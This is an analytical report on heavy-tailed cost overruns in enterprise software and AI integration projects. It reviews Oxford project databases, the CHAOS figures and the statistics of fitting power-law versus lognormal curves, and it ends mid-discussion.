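# Heavy-tailed failure in enterprise software and AI integration projects

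## What counts as an overrun, a failed project and a heavy tail

Enterprise software handles an organisation's daily work, such as payroll, ordering, accounts or insurance claims. Organisations regularly run projects to install or replace it, and now also to bring AI models into the same work. Each project starts with a cost estimate. The usual measure of risk is the average overrun, which is the average amount by which the final cost exceeded the estimate across many finished projects.

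A manager who knows the average overrun may still know little about the risk. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared budgets with final costs for 1,471 IT projects and found an average overrun of 27%. One project in six, however, overran by 200% on average. If the averages count every project equally, those projects alone add about 33 points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have finished about 8% under budget on average. A manager who added 27% to every budget would set aside too much for most projects and far too little for the one in six with very large overruns.

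### Three outcomes that people call failure

A project can cost more or take longer than planned, or its sponsor can abandon it before anyone uses the system. A project can also have a deployment failure, in which the system goes live and then causes harm or loss.

Suppose an insurer approves $10 million and eighteen months for an AI system that sorts claims and pays the simple ones. The project costs $25 million and takes three years, and the system then runs well for a decade. This project had a large overrun but no other problems.

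Suppose instead that the insurer stops after four months and $2 million because a trial shows that the model sorts claims no better than the clerks. The insurer has abandoned the project, but it has spent only a fifth of the budget and harmed nobody, and stopping may have been the best decision.

Or suppose the system arrives on time for $9.8 million, but in its second year it rejects thousands of valid claims, and the insurer pays $60 million in compensation and fines. The project would still score very well on cost and schedule.

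Most of the statistical work covers only the cost and schedule of completed projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) separates "process performance", keeping to budget and schedule, from "product performance", meeting users' needs. It studies process performance because archives record costs, whereas researchers usually measure product performance through surveys, whose fixed scales cut off extreme values. Its cost figures also exclude maintenance and operation. A database of this kind would not include the insurer's $60 million.

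The same researchers also left out terminated projects, because organisations tend not to track their final figures. They argue that including these projects would only make the record look worse, since organisations terminate projects that are in serious trouble. That is probably right for money wasted, but not necessarily for the ratio of actual to estimated cost. The insurer's cancelled trial, for example, would be recorded at 0.2, or 80% below its estimate. Some surveys of AI rollouts instead report an abandonment rate, which gives the share of projects that stopped but not how much each one lost.

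Real cases, and retellings of them, often mix these outcomes. Levi Strauss, the clothing company, planned to move its computer systems to a single platform on a proposed budget of less than $5 million. During the switchover it could not fill orders and closed its three US distribution centres for a week, and in 2008 it took a $192.5 million charge against earnings. Flyvbjerg and Budzier use the case to open an article about overruns. The charge was nearly 40 times the budget, but that ratio is not a cost overrun, because they give no final cost for building the system and much of the trouble they describe is interrupted business. Their example of Hershey, the confectioner, is a clearer deployment failure. A new ordering system kept the company from shipping $100 million worth of candy in time for Halloween, and quarterly earnings fell by 18.6%.

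### The overrun ratio and its baseline

The overrun ratio is the actual cost divided by the estimated cost, both in the same currency and at constant prices. A project with a ratio of 1 was on budget, and one with a ratio of 2 cost twice the estimate. Overruns given as percentages are easy to misread, because an overrun of 200% is a ratio of 3.

The ratio gives every project equal weight, regardless of size. The largest ratio in the 2022 data, about 280, came from a small workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That loss would be minor for most large organisations. A heavy tail in the ratios therefore shows how wrong estimates can be. Whether the projects in that tail also account for most of the money lost depends on whether large projects exceed their budgets by ratios as high as small ones do.

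The overrun ratio also depends on which estimate the final cost is divided by, because estimates change during a project. Say the insurer's chief executive announced the claims system at $6 million, the board approved it at $10 million in the final business case, and managers raised the budget to $22 million halfway through. If the final cost is $25 million, the overrun ratio is 4.2 against the announcement, 2.5 against the business case and 1.1 against the revised budget.

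Researchers disagree about which baseline to use. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, critics of the Oxford work, wanted to use the budget at contract signing, arguing that an earlier baseline inflates overruns. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the choice depends on the purpose. They accepted the contract budget for judging a contractor, but held that judging whether decision makers had good information requires the estimate they had when they decided, because a later estimate cannot have informed the decision. Their reply is convincing for anyone who has to approve a project and wants to know how wrong the estimate may be. From here on, this report therefore uses the estimate in force at the final decision to invest.

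Measuring overruns from the formal decision to go ahead is a fairly cautious choice. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) also use this baseline in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, and note that overruns would be significantly higher against a draft business case or an early feasibility study. The formal decision can also come long after the real one, when nobody would stop the project any more.

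Estimates also differ in how much reserve they include. Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2012), in *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, found that the estimates in their data usually included a contingency sum, so only costs beyond that sum count as overruns. The IT estimates in the 2022 data typically included little contingency, at most about 15%. The same overrun ratio can therefore reflect different amounts of unexpected cost.

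Replacing the baseline partway through a project, or rebaselining, does more harm to the evidence. For *Information Technology* (2008), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, surveyed the managers of 180 projects drawn at random from 778 major federal IT projects. It estimated that agencies had rebaselined 48% of the projects, and about half of those at least twice. Managers mostly cited changes in requirements or funding, which can be good reasons. But GAO warned that a new baseline can also hide an overrun, and it had found earlier that rebaselining reset the measured cost growth to zero in defence programmes. Congress later required the Defense Department to report against the original baseline as well.

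Projects in the deepest trouble most need new budgets, so a database that measures overruns against the latest budgets would tend to lose its extreme values first and could look thin-tailed for that reason alone. Schedules have the same problem. National Savings and Investments, a state-owned UK savings organisation, reset the plan for its transformation programme in July 2024 and now expects to finish in March 2028 (UK Parliament, Public Accounts Committee, 2025). If it does, the programme will count as on time when measured against the reset plan, even though it will be four years later than originally planned.

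### How fast the chance of an extreme falls

The exceedance probability, written P(X > x), describes how often large overrun ratios occur. It is the share of projects whose overrun ratio X ends above some value x. This share falls as x grows, and in a heavy tail it falls slowly.

In a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of a value falls very fast as the value gets further from the average. Normal distributions arise when many small independent errors add up, some of them cancelling others. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) compares public-sector IT projects with a thin-tailed model in which nearly 99 projects in 100 finish between 30% under budget and 25% over. In the paper's data, 18% went more than 25% over. If the model is a normal curve, its standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, and it in effect rules out a project doubling its cost, since that result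 would be more than nine standard deviations from the average.

A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. Lognormal distributions arise when errors multiply, as when a project takes a third longer than planned and its team costs a fifth more. They suit costs because they have no values below zero. They have a long upper tail, but their mean and variance are always finite.

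A power law, or Pareto distribution, has a heavier tail still. Above some threshold m,

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

where a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail. The formula covers only values above m, so most projects can sit quietly near their budgets while the tail follows a power law. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, points out that few real quantities follow one over their whole range.

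If m = 2 and a = 1.3, then among projects that have already reached twice their estimate, the share that ends above 4 times the estimate is (4/2)^(−1.3), or 41%. About 12% exceed 10 times and 5% exceed 20 times. The table compares these figures with three invented alternatives. The normal curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which is unrealistically wide because it would give one project in six a negative cost. Both lognormals have a median of 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm.

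| Share of already doubled projects that end above: | 4 times | 10 times | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.69 | 14% | 0.3% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 55% | 19% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Power law, a = 1.3 | 41% | 12% | 5% | 0.6% |

Even the generous normal curve is useless beyond 4 times the estimate. The wide lognormal is harder to distinguish from the power law. It puts more projects in the tail than the power law does up to 20 times the estimate and fewer by 100 times, where a sample of a few hundred projects may contain no cases. Newman cautions that a power law is only one of several candidates for data this skewed, and whether IT overruns follow a power law or a lognormal is disputed.

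Under the power law, unlike the other distributions, each doubling of x multiplies the exceedance probability by the same factor, here 0.41. Of the projects that pass 4 times the estimate, 41% will pass 8 times, and of those, 41% will pass 16 times, so the chance of a further doubling does not fall as the overrun grows.

The exponent also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. An outcome ten times larger is 10^a times less likely to be exceeded. If a is 1 or less, the probability shrinks no faster than the outcomes grow, so each further tenfold stretch of the tail adds at least as much to the mean as the one before it, and the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared values, so it is infinite if a is 2 or less.

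Newman explains that if a distribution has an infinite mean, the average of one sample is not a reliable guide to the average of the next, since a single new extreme value can change it a lot. Any actual set of projects still has a finite average, and no real project costs an infinite amount, because sponsors run out of money or patience.

An exponent of 1.3 gives a finite mean and an infinite variance. With m = 2, which covers projects that cost at least double their estimate, half cost less than 3.4 times the estimate, but the mean, a·m/(a − 1), is 8.7 times. A small error in the exponent changes the mean a lot, since it would be 12 at a = 1.2 and 22 at a = 1.1. Newman also derives the share of the total held by the largest cases. If all the estimates were equal, the worst tenth of these projects would account for about 59% of the group's cost. The largest overrun also grows with the number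 of projects, roughly as n^(1/a), so ten times as many projects bring a largest overrun about six times as large. An organisation with no large overruns may therefore have run too few projects to see one.

### Two ways of printing the exponent

Papers report the exponent of a power law in two ways, and confusing them changes the conclusion. Some give the tail exponent a, taken from the probability of exceeding x. Others give the exponent of the probability density (how concentrated outcomes are around x), which is always a + 1.

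The 2022 study of IT overruns reports a density exponent of 2.3, which is equivalent to a tail exponent of 1.3. The 2026 paper, which shares two of its authors, reports tail exponents, as does work in other fields. For example, *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) gives a tail exponent of 0.75 for the cost of power cuts at one utility. The quickest way to tell which exponent a paper uses is to find the value at which it says the mean becomes infinite, which is 2 for a density exponent and 1 for a tail exponent.

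A reader who takes the printed 2.3 for a tail exponent would wrongly conclude that the variance is finite and that only 0.5% of projects that at least double their estimate exceed 20 times it. The correct figure is 5%. All exponents from here on are tail exponents.

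## Databases of finished projects: how IT compares with infrastructure

Most of the large collections of data on IT overruns come from one research group, led by Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier at the University of Oxford. The group began with about 1,500 IT projects and now has more than 5,000, along with thousands of roads, dams, power stations and other construction projects. In every version of the data, most IT projects finish near or below budget, and roughly one in six goes well over. The size of those large overruns varies greatly between versions.

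### The first sample

Flyvbjerg and Budzier took 92% of their 1,471 projects from public agencies and 83% from the United States, and found little difference between these and the rest. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), a working paper on the same projects, explains how they collected the sample. They approached about 200 private organisations, of which 20 took part, and obtained 142 projects. Another 149 came from reports by the American and British public auditors. The other 1,180, or 80% of the sample, came from forms that US federal agencies must file with the White House budget office for each IT project.

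These forms are a weak record of final costs. Budzier and Flyvbjerg counted a project as finished once it had spent at least 90% of its budget, so some projects may still have had large bills to come. Sponsors had approved 68% of the sample in 2008 or later, less than four years before the first article appeared, which limits how many long projects it could include. Both the cutoff and the recent approval dates probably make the sample understate overruns. The auditors' reports probably overstate them, because auditors tend to look at projects that are large or already in trouble.

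The standard deviation around the 27% average overrun was 82 percentage points. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also calculated the skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and the kurtosis, which measures how much weight lies in its extremes. On the scale they use, both are zero for a normal curve. Both were higher for IT than for the construction projects they studied. The skewness for IT was 3.76, about twice that for construction, and the kurtosis was 18.79.

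Skewness and kurtosis are poor measures for comparing heavy tails. Under a power law, skewness is infinite if the tail exponent is 3 or less, and kurtosis is infinite if it is 4 or less. In a real sample, both tend to rise as projects are added, so they partly reflect sample size. IT was more skewed than construction in these data, but a ratio such as "twice as skewed" is unreliable.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg then split the projects into three groups. About 77% finished between 30% under budget and 48% over, and averaged 3.6% over. Another 6% finished more than 30% under budget, which the researchers attributed to budget cuts, not good management. The remaining 17% went more than 48% over budget, by 197% on average. The researchers fitted a power law to this last group by hand, with a tail exponent of 2.1.

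A power law that starts at 48% over budget and has an exponent of 2.1 implies an average overrun of 183% in the tail, close to the 197% Budzier and Flyvbjerg observed. The first sample therefore fits a tail with a finite mean and, barely, a finite variance. They nevertheless write that the mean does not converge, which is wrong for any exponent above 1. They also advise that a project 20% over budget at its halfway point should expect to finish 540% over, because 20 to the power 2.1 is about 540. That result depends on the units, since writing the same overrun as 0.2 gives about 3%.

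The working paper offers some evidence on whether the tail matters in dollar terms. The average budget was $122 million and the average final cost was $167 million, so the projects together cost 37% more than planned. That is higher than the 27% average of the individual projects' overruns, so large projects were apparently no safer than small ones. But the most expensive project cost $33 billion and alone accounts for $22 million of the $167 million average, so this result may depend heavily on that one project.

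Budzier and Flyvbjerg studied 1,355 public-sector projects with support from McKinsey. The median project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than planned. Among the 18% that went more than 25% over budget, the median overrun was 130%. Each extra year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average overrun.

The risk also varied with the type of work. About a quarter of standard software projects ended in the tail, compared with 18% for bespoke software and 14% for IT infrastructure. This result does not fit well with the group's later suggestion that bespoke design drives extreme overruns.

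Budzier and Flyvbjerg report in the public-sector study that half of the projects had their budgets cut by 75% on average. This figure is hard to accept as it stands, because only 6% of projects in the working paper finished more than 30% under budget. The median overrun also could not be zero if half of the finished projects had cost a quarter of their budgets. The cuts may refer to yearly funding or to unfinished projects.

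### The same share under different definitions

By 2012 the database had grown to more than 5,400 IT projects. McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* reported that projects budgeted above $15 million ran 45% over budget on average and delivered 56% less value than predicted. The total overrun across the database was $66 billion. McKinsey also reported that 17% of IT projects became "black swans", which it defined as large projects more than 200% over budget.

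*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared online in July 2025, is the newest and largest comparison. Percival, who writes a newsletter on public-sector transformation, summarizes its main figures. The study covers 11,011 projects of 23 types, 5,360 of them in IT, and measures overruns from the final decision to invest. About 41% of the IT projects went over budget, and 18% went over by more than 50%, with an average overrun of 453% in that second group.

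| Version of the data | IT projects | What counts as extreme | Share of projects | Overruns in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample (2011) | 1,471 | more than 48% over | 17% | mean 197% |
| McKinsey (2012) | 5,400 | more than 200% over | 17% | up to 400% |
| Public sector (2013) | 1,355 | more than 25% over | 18% | median 130% |
| Comparison of 23 types (2026) | 5,360 | more than 50% over | 18% | mean 453% |

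The share stays at 17% or 18% while the definition moves from 25% over budget to 200%. The four rows cannot all describe the same distribution, and the McKinsey row is the most likely to be wrong. McKinsey's later article, *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*, covers more than 6,000 projects completed between 2001 and 2017, and only 14% of the public projects and 7% of the private ones went at least 100% over budget. Someone in 2012 may have misreported an average overrun of 200% as a minimum.

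The first and last rows have almost the same threshold and almost the same share of projects in the tail, yet the average overrun in the tail more than doubles. The added projects may have been worse, but individual projects may also account for part of the increase. If the 5,360 projects include the $1,500 workflow project from the 2022 data, which cost about 280 times its budget, it alone adds about 29 percentage points to the 453% average.

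McKinsey's later article is more useful for studying the tail because it reports two thresholds and separates public from private projects. In the public sector, 14% of projects at least doubled their budgets and 4% reached five times the budget, so about 29% of those that doubled also reached five times. A power law with an exponent of 1.3 would give 30%. Of the private projects that doubled, only about 14% reached five times, which suggests a thinner tail.

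McKinsey suggests that private companies more often have procedures for stopping failing projects. If so, part of the difference may arise because the article covers completed projects. If a company cancels a project at twice its budget, the project is left out of the data and never reaches five times its budget, though the company has still spent the money.

The effect of duration is less settled than the early figures suggested. McKinsey's 2012 article reported 15% more overrun for every extra year, well above the 4.2 points in the public-sector study. In the later data, overruns rose steeply with planned duration only for public projects. The few long private projects seemed to overrun less, but that result was not statistically significant.

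### IT beside roads, rail and nuclear power

IT projects go over budget less often than most types of construction project. According to Percival's summary of the 2026 study, 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games went over budget, compared with 41% of IT projects. IT ranks in the middle of the 23 project types for the share of projects that go more than 50% over budget. But the IT projects that do go that far over exceed their budgets by an average of 453%, and only nuclear waste storage has a similar average.

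An older chart by Flyvbjerg and Budzier, with data collected up to 2015, adds roads and rail. Jørgensen's slides, *How to identify risky IT projects*, reproduce it. The last column below is calculated from the other two and gives a minimum, because it assumes that projects not over budget were exactly on budget.

| Project type | Projects over budget | Mean overrun, all projects | Mean overrun of those over budget, at least |
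|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 10 in 10 | 219% | 219% |
| Roads | 9 in 10 | 20% | 22% |
| Rail | 9 in 10 | 45% | 50% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 9 in 10 | 34% | 38% |
| Dams | 7 in 10 | 90% | 129% |
| Energy | 6 in 10 | 36% | 60% |
| IT | 5 in 10 | 107% | 214% |

A road project will almost certainly go over budget, but a reserve of a quarter or a half of the budget would usually cover the overrun. An IT project has an even chance of staying within budget, but if it overruns, its total cost averages at least three times the budget.

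Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimate a tail exponent of 0.92 for IT and above 1 for all 22 other project types, which would make IT the only type with an infinite mean. This ranking is uncertain. An earlier paper by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn found that the Olympic Games, which have overrun by 172% on average since 1960, also had an infinite mean and variance. Only a few dozen Games have taken place in that time, so the estimated exponent could easily end up on either side of 1. The estimate for IT has also fallen, from 2.1 in the first sample to 1.3 in the 2022 study and 0.92 now.

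Differences in what gets counted could also make IT look worse than infrastructure. An IT database can include projects with budgets of a few thousand dollars, where one unexpected month of work multiplies the cost, while railway projects are much larger. Road and rail estimates also tend to contain more contingency. A fair test would compare projects of similar size and add the same contingency to each. IT might still have the heaviest tail in that test, since the gap is wide, but the exponents would probably change.

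### How far one database can be trusted

These studies are not independent. Flyvbjerg and Budzier wrote or supplied data for all of them. The 2011 article and *Double Whammy* use exactly the same projects, and the public-sector study draws on the same kinds of sources. The 2022 power-law study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues covers 5,392 IT projects, and the 2026 comparison covers 5,360. According to the strategy+business review *Why do large projects go over budget?*, Flyvbjerg's 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done* also reports that 18% of IT projects go more than 50% over budget, and that those projects overrun by 447% on average. These figures are so close that they almost certainly come from largely the same projects.

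Outsiders cannot easily check the fits either. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who objected to the group's baseline, also wanted the researchers to publish their data. In their 2018 reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed in principle but wrote that the organisations supplying figures often insist on confidentiality.

The rest of that exchange concerned the group's original 258 transport projects, but it also applies to the IT data, because they were collected the same way. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the sample did not represent all transport projects and was too small, calculating that it should have had 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that they had said in 2002 that the sample was probably unrepresentative, and that the required sample size hardly depends on the size of a large population. For example, a poll in Iceland needs about as many respondents as one in the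 United States.

They are right about sample size in general, but neither side's argument resolves much about the tail. A sample of 383 would contain about four overruns of a size that occurs in one project in a hundred. Four cases are little evidence of how quickly still larger overruns become rare, even if the average overrun is statistically significant.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also argued that their sample understates overruns. Organisations that keep good records probably manage projects well, close monitoring may itself improve results, and managers with bad results may withhold them or choose the most flattering figures. These are good reasons to expect a bias towards success in data that organisations volunteer, as the 20 private organisations in the first IT sample did, but they apply much less to projects taken from auditors' reports.

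The two sides also disagreed about outliers. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accused their critics of using data with the extreme values removed. Removing a value is reasonable if it is a recording error, such as a misplaced decimal point. But a study of rare large overruns is about the extreme values, and removing them for being extreme will produce a thin tail whatever the projects cost. The best practice is to check each extreme value against the project's documents, which again requires access to the data.

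### The CHAOS figures

The best-known rival source is the CHAOS report, first published in 1994 by the Standish Group, an American research firm. The 1994 report classed 16% of software projects as successful, 53% as "challenged" and 31% as failed. Governments and researchers quoted its average cost overrun of 189% for years, but the report doesn't help estimate the tail.

Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (2006), could not establish what Standish's 189% figure measured. Standish's publications described it as the overrun of challenged projects, as the overrun of challenged and cancelled projects together, and as a cost equal to 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of only 89%. They got about 89% when they recalculated the average overrun from Standish's breakdown. Three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 had found average overruns of 33% or 34%.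 Those surveys included successful projects, which Standish left out, but Standish classed only 16% of projects as successful, too few to explain the gap.

Selection may explain more. Standish said its staff had contacted a random sample of senior IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". It declined to explain its method to Jørgensen and Moløkken, saying this would be like giving its business away. The two researchers said they had not proved the figure wrong, but argued that nobody should rely on it until Standish disclosed its definitions and sampling.

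Standish's average later fell to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 45% in 2000. Jørgensen and Moløkken thought this drop was too fast to be a real improvement and suspected that the samples had become more representative. Jim Johnson, Standish's founder, told the software news site InfoQ that he and his colleagues were also surprised by the 1996 results and left them unpublished while they investigated. He instead attributed the changes to shifts in how companies developed software in the mid-1990s. His explanation does not settle what the 189% measured.

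A separate problem with the Standish success rates is that a company can raise its own rate by padding its estimates. Standish counts a project as a success only if it meets its original estimates of cost, time and functions. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) examines this problem using 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 real projects.

Eveleens (2009) gave examples in slides on the same research. One organisation judged its projects on whether they stayed within budget, and its managers added large safety margins. Its cost forecasts differed from the actual costs by a median of 233%, but 67% of its projects counted as successes. A second organisation's forecasts differed by a median of just 12%, but only 59% of its projects counted as successes, or 35% when its forecasts of functionality were included.

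### Records from outside Oxford

The organisation with the padded budgets, a large mobile phone operator with 867 projects, also provides the best independent evidence of a heavy tail. *Double Whammy*, in which Budzier and Flyvbjerg review earlier studies, reports that the operator's median project came in 38% under budget, but the average was 286% over. The upper half of the projects must therefore have overrun by at least 610% on average. Although most budgets had generous margins, a minority of projects cost many times their estimates.

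Other portfolios that Chris Verhoef's group analysed had no comparable gap. At a financial services company with 140 projects, the median project was 2% under budget and the average was 16% over. Another organisation, with 165 projects, had an average overrun of about zero. In that study, however, the researchers excluded almost half of their sample as outliers before running a regression, so the spread must have been wide. Some organisations seem to have heavier tails than others, and pooling their projects in one database hides this.

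Surveys are less useful here because most report only averages. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (2003), found that 60–80% of projects overran on effort or schedule, and that the average overrun was 30–40%. That share is much higher than Oxford's 41%, but it includes schedule overruns as well as effort overruns, and the baseline may differ. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold point out that one of their own surveys compared results with the effort developers thought most likely, an estimate without the buffer that a budget usually includes.

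Mark Keil and colleagues surveyed IT auditors about projects they had worked on, and separated the bad projects from the rest. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that 30–40% of the projects had "escalated", meaning that they had kept absorbing money and time. Those projects ended 156% over budget, compared with 18% for the others. Auditors may remember disasters better than routine work, and may see a disproportionate number of them, so the difference in overruns is more informative than the share of projects that escalated.

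Jørgensen's slides describe a similar concentration. In what he presents as a typical distribution for software projects, 30% overran by at least 100%, and the largest 10% of overruns made up half of the total. He does not identify the sample. He also describes one project in which the developers overestimated more than half of the tasks, but a few very large underestimates still left the total estimate 15% too low.

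Cost overruns look less extreme in the records of one German company. Schürhoff, Hanenberg and Gruhn (2023), in *An empirical study on a single company's cost estimations of 338 software projects*, collected data on fixed-price projects that the software firm Adesso carried out between 2011 and mid-2016. To protect commercial secrets, they released only each project's cost performance index (CPI), which is the estimated cost of the completed work divided by its actual cost. For a finished project, the CPI is the inverse of the overrun ratio, so a project that cost twice its estimate has a CPI of 0.5.

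Derek Jones (2022), in *Analysis of Cost Performance Index for 338 projects*, calculated an average cost performance index (CPI) of 1.02 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Figures like these can make a company's estimates look about right and its misses modest even when some overruns are very large, because every project that costs more than double its estimate, whether three times or a hundred times, has a CPI between 0 and 0.5. If just under a tenth of the projects had cost ten times their estimates and the rest had cost 11% less than estimated, the CPI would have the same average and standard deviation, but the average overrun would be about 77%.

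Jones's second figure makes such a tail unlikely. When he weighted each project by its duration, as a rough proxy for labour, the average CPI fell to 0.96. If duration tracks actual cost well, the company's total costs were only about 4% above its estimates, too small an excess for a few overruns to have dominated the total. But duration is an imperfect proxy, because a firm in trouble often adds people as well as time.

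Neither of Jones's averages shows the worst case, so some of Adesso's projects may have had large overruns, but these do not seem to have largely determined the total. A supplier on fixed-price contracts has strong reasons to avoid large overruns, because it pays for them itself and, as Jones notes, its creditors and shareholders would not tolerate a long run of underestimated projects. The index measures Adesso's costs, not its clients'. A client pays the agreed price for the contracted work but may still overspend on contract changes, its own staff and connecting the new software to its other systems.

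## Whether IT cost overruns follow a power law

The case for a power law rests mostly on the 2022 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, they found a tail exponent of 1.3, which implies a finite mean. They nevertheless concluded that the average cost overrun of IT projects does not exist. Their data are good evidence of a very heavy tail but weak evidence that the average does not exist.

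### The sample

The researchers asked 367 firms for project records, and 29 agreed. Some were software suppliers or consultancies with many clients, so the 29 firms supplied records of 2,739 projects from 872 firms. Another 2,653 projects came from 104 US government agencies, through freedom-of-information requests for the same kind of budget forms that had supplied most of the researchers' first sample. The combined 5,392 projects were completed between 2002 and 2014 in 66 countries and cost a total of $56.5 billion in 2015 prices. The researchers had both an estimate and a final cost for 4,677 of them.

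Only 8% of the firms took part, and the researchers accepted only firms that formally tracked estimates and results. The researchers set no minimum project size and found no significant change in overruns over the 13 years.

The median overrun ratio was 1.0, the mean was 1.8 and the largest was 280. The standard deviation was 8.5, but two projects, with ratios of 280 and 240, account for about 40% of the variance. A different sample of the same size could easily have had a much smaller or larger standard deviation.

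The projects were also much smaller than those in the group's first sample. The average estimate for a public project was $8.8 million, compared with an average budget of $122 million in the earlier, mostly public data. This time the researchers probably counted each project within a large federal programme separately. Separate counting tends to produce more extreme ratios, because an overrun in one part of a programme no longer offsets an underrun in another.

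### Fitting the curve

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out the procedure the researchers followed. Clauset and colleagues warned that the common method of fitting a power law, drawing a straight line through a plot with logarithmic scales, can give badly wrong exponents and cannot show whether the data follow a power law at all.

Their procedure starts by estimating the exponent above a chosen threshold m:

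a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m)

n is the number of projects above the threshold m, and xᵢ is the overrun ratio of each one. Projects further above m make the sum larger and the exponent smaller. With m = 1, which includes all 1,870 projects that went over budget, the exponent was 2.2.

The researchers next tried every possible threshold and kept the one where the curve best fit the data. They measured fit by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the actual and predicted shares of projects below any given ratio. The best threshold was 2.0, which left 495 projects and lowered the exponent to 1.3.

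To estimate the uncertainty in these numbers, they used bootstrapping, drawing 5,000 random samples from their data and repeating the fit on each. The threshold averaged 2.05 with a standard deviation of 1.22, and the exponent averaged 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20. They also give a smaller error for the exponent, 0.058, but that figure treats the threshold as known. Using the larger error, the exponent is more than three standard deviations below 2, which makes a finite variance unlikely, but less than two above 1, so the fit does not firmly rule out an infinite mean.

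The next step tests whether a power law is plausible by generating artificial samples from the fitted curve and counting how many lie further from their own best fit than the real data do from theirs. The share was 27% by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and 18% by the Anderson-Darling statistic, which gives more weight to the tails. A power law could easily have produced these data, but another curve might have too, so the last step compares the power law with a lognormal.

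Of the 4,677 IT projects in the study, 495 (10.6%) were in the tail, meaning they cost more than double their estimates. The study reported the share as 26.5%, but the *Author's clarification* (2023), which the journal published later, explains that this is a share of the 1,870 projects that went over budget. Applying the 26.5% to all projects would distort every forecast made with the curve. For example, the chance that a project costs more than ten times its estimate is about 1.3%, but starting from 26.5% would give 3.3%.

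### Different kinds of project

A mixture of ordinary distributions can look like a power law. If the cost of routine upgrades varies little and the cost of novel systems varies a lot, the pooled data may have a heavy tail even though neither group does. Flyvbjerg and colleagues checked for this by splitting the data in several ways.

| Group | Projects | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Largest ratio |
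|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning | 1,612 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 80 |
| Human resource management | 459 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38 |
| Management information systems | 216 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 80 |
| Supply chain management | 684 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 280 |
| Other types | 1,706 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 240 |
| Public sector | 2,759 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 240 |
| Private sector | 1,748 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 280 |

Enterprise resource planning systems, which combine functions such as finance and purchasing, had the lowest average overrun, but one such project cost 80 times its estimate. Every type of system had a tail that looked like a power law, and the differences between the tails were not statistically significant. The researchers got the same result when they divided the projects into thirds by estimated cost, compared federal projects with those from firms, and compared short projects with long ones. The 593 projects whose organisation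 appeared only once in the data also had a power-law tail, so a few organisations with many bad projects cannot explain the whole pattern.

These splits make a simple mixture less likely. The tails could still differ, because a test on the few extreme cases in each group can miss a large difference. McKinsey's later figures, for instance, suggest a much thinner tail for private projects than for public ones. *Theorizing outliers*, a 2014 Oxford doctoral thesis on 4,307 IT projects from 190 organisations, also fitted power laws to the tails, but it linked the odds of an extreme result to a project's estimated cost and duration. It also linked them to how unusual people thought the project was, the team's skills and motivation, and how well managers monitored the work.

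For someone approving a project, a mixture may be just as dangerous as a true power law. If nobody can tell beforehand which projects belong to the volatile group, every project carries some of that group's risk.

There is less evidence on time and labour. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedules for 962 projects and found a tail exponent of 2.3 above a threshold of 1.08. Both the mean and the variance are finite at that exponent. Of the projects that take at least twice as long as planned, about 2.5% would take at least ten times as long as planned, compared with 12% for cost. For labour, the exponent was 1.6 above a threshold of 1.49. That result comes from only 158 projects, most of them probably below the threshold, so the test had little chance of rejecting a power law even if labour overruns don't follow one.

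### The lognormal alternative

Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that a power law fits "clearly" better than a lognormal. But each of their tests used a different part of the data.

| Test | Counts projects above | Projects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law alone | 2 times the estimate | 495 | Plausible (p = 0.18 and 0.27) |
| Lognormal alone | 10 times the estimate | Roughly 60 or more | Rejected (p = 0.02 and 0.03) |
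| Direct comparison | 1 times the estimate | 1,870 | Power law better (p < 0.001) |

A direct comparison of the power law and the lognormal needs the same cut-off for both, and the researchers chose 1. At that cut-off, the power law fit better than the lognormal, but its exponent was 2.2, not 1.3, so its mean and variance were finite.

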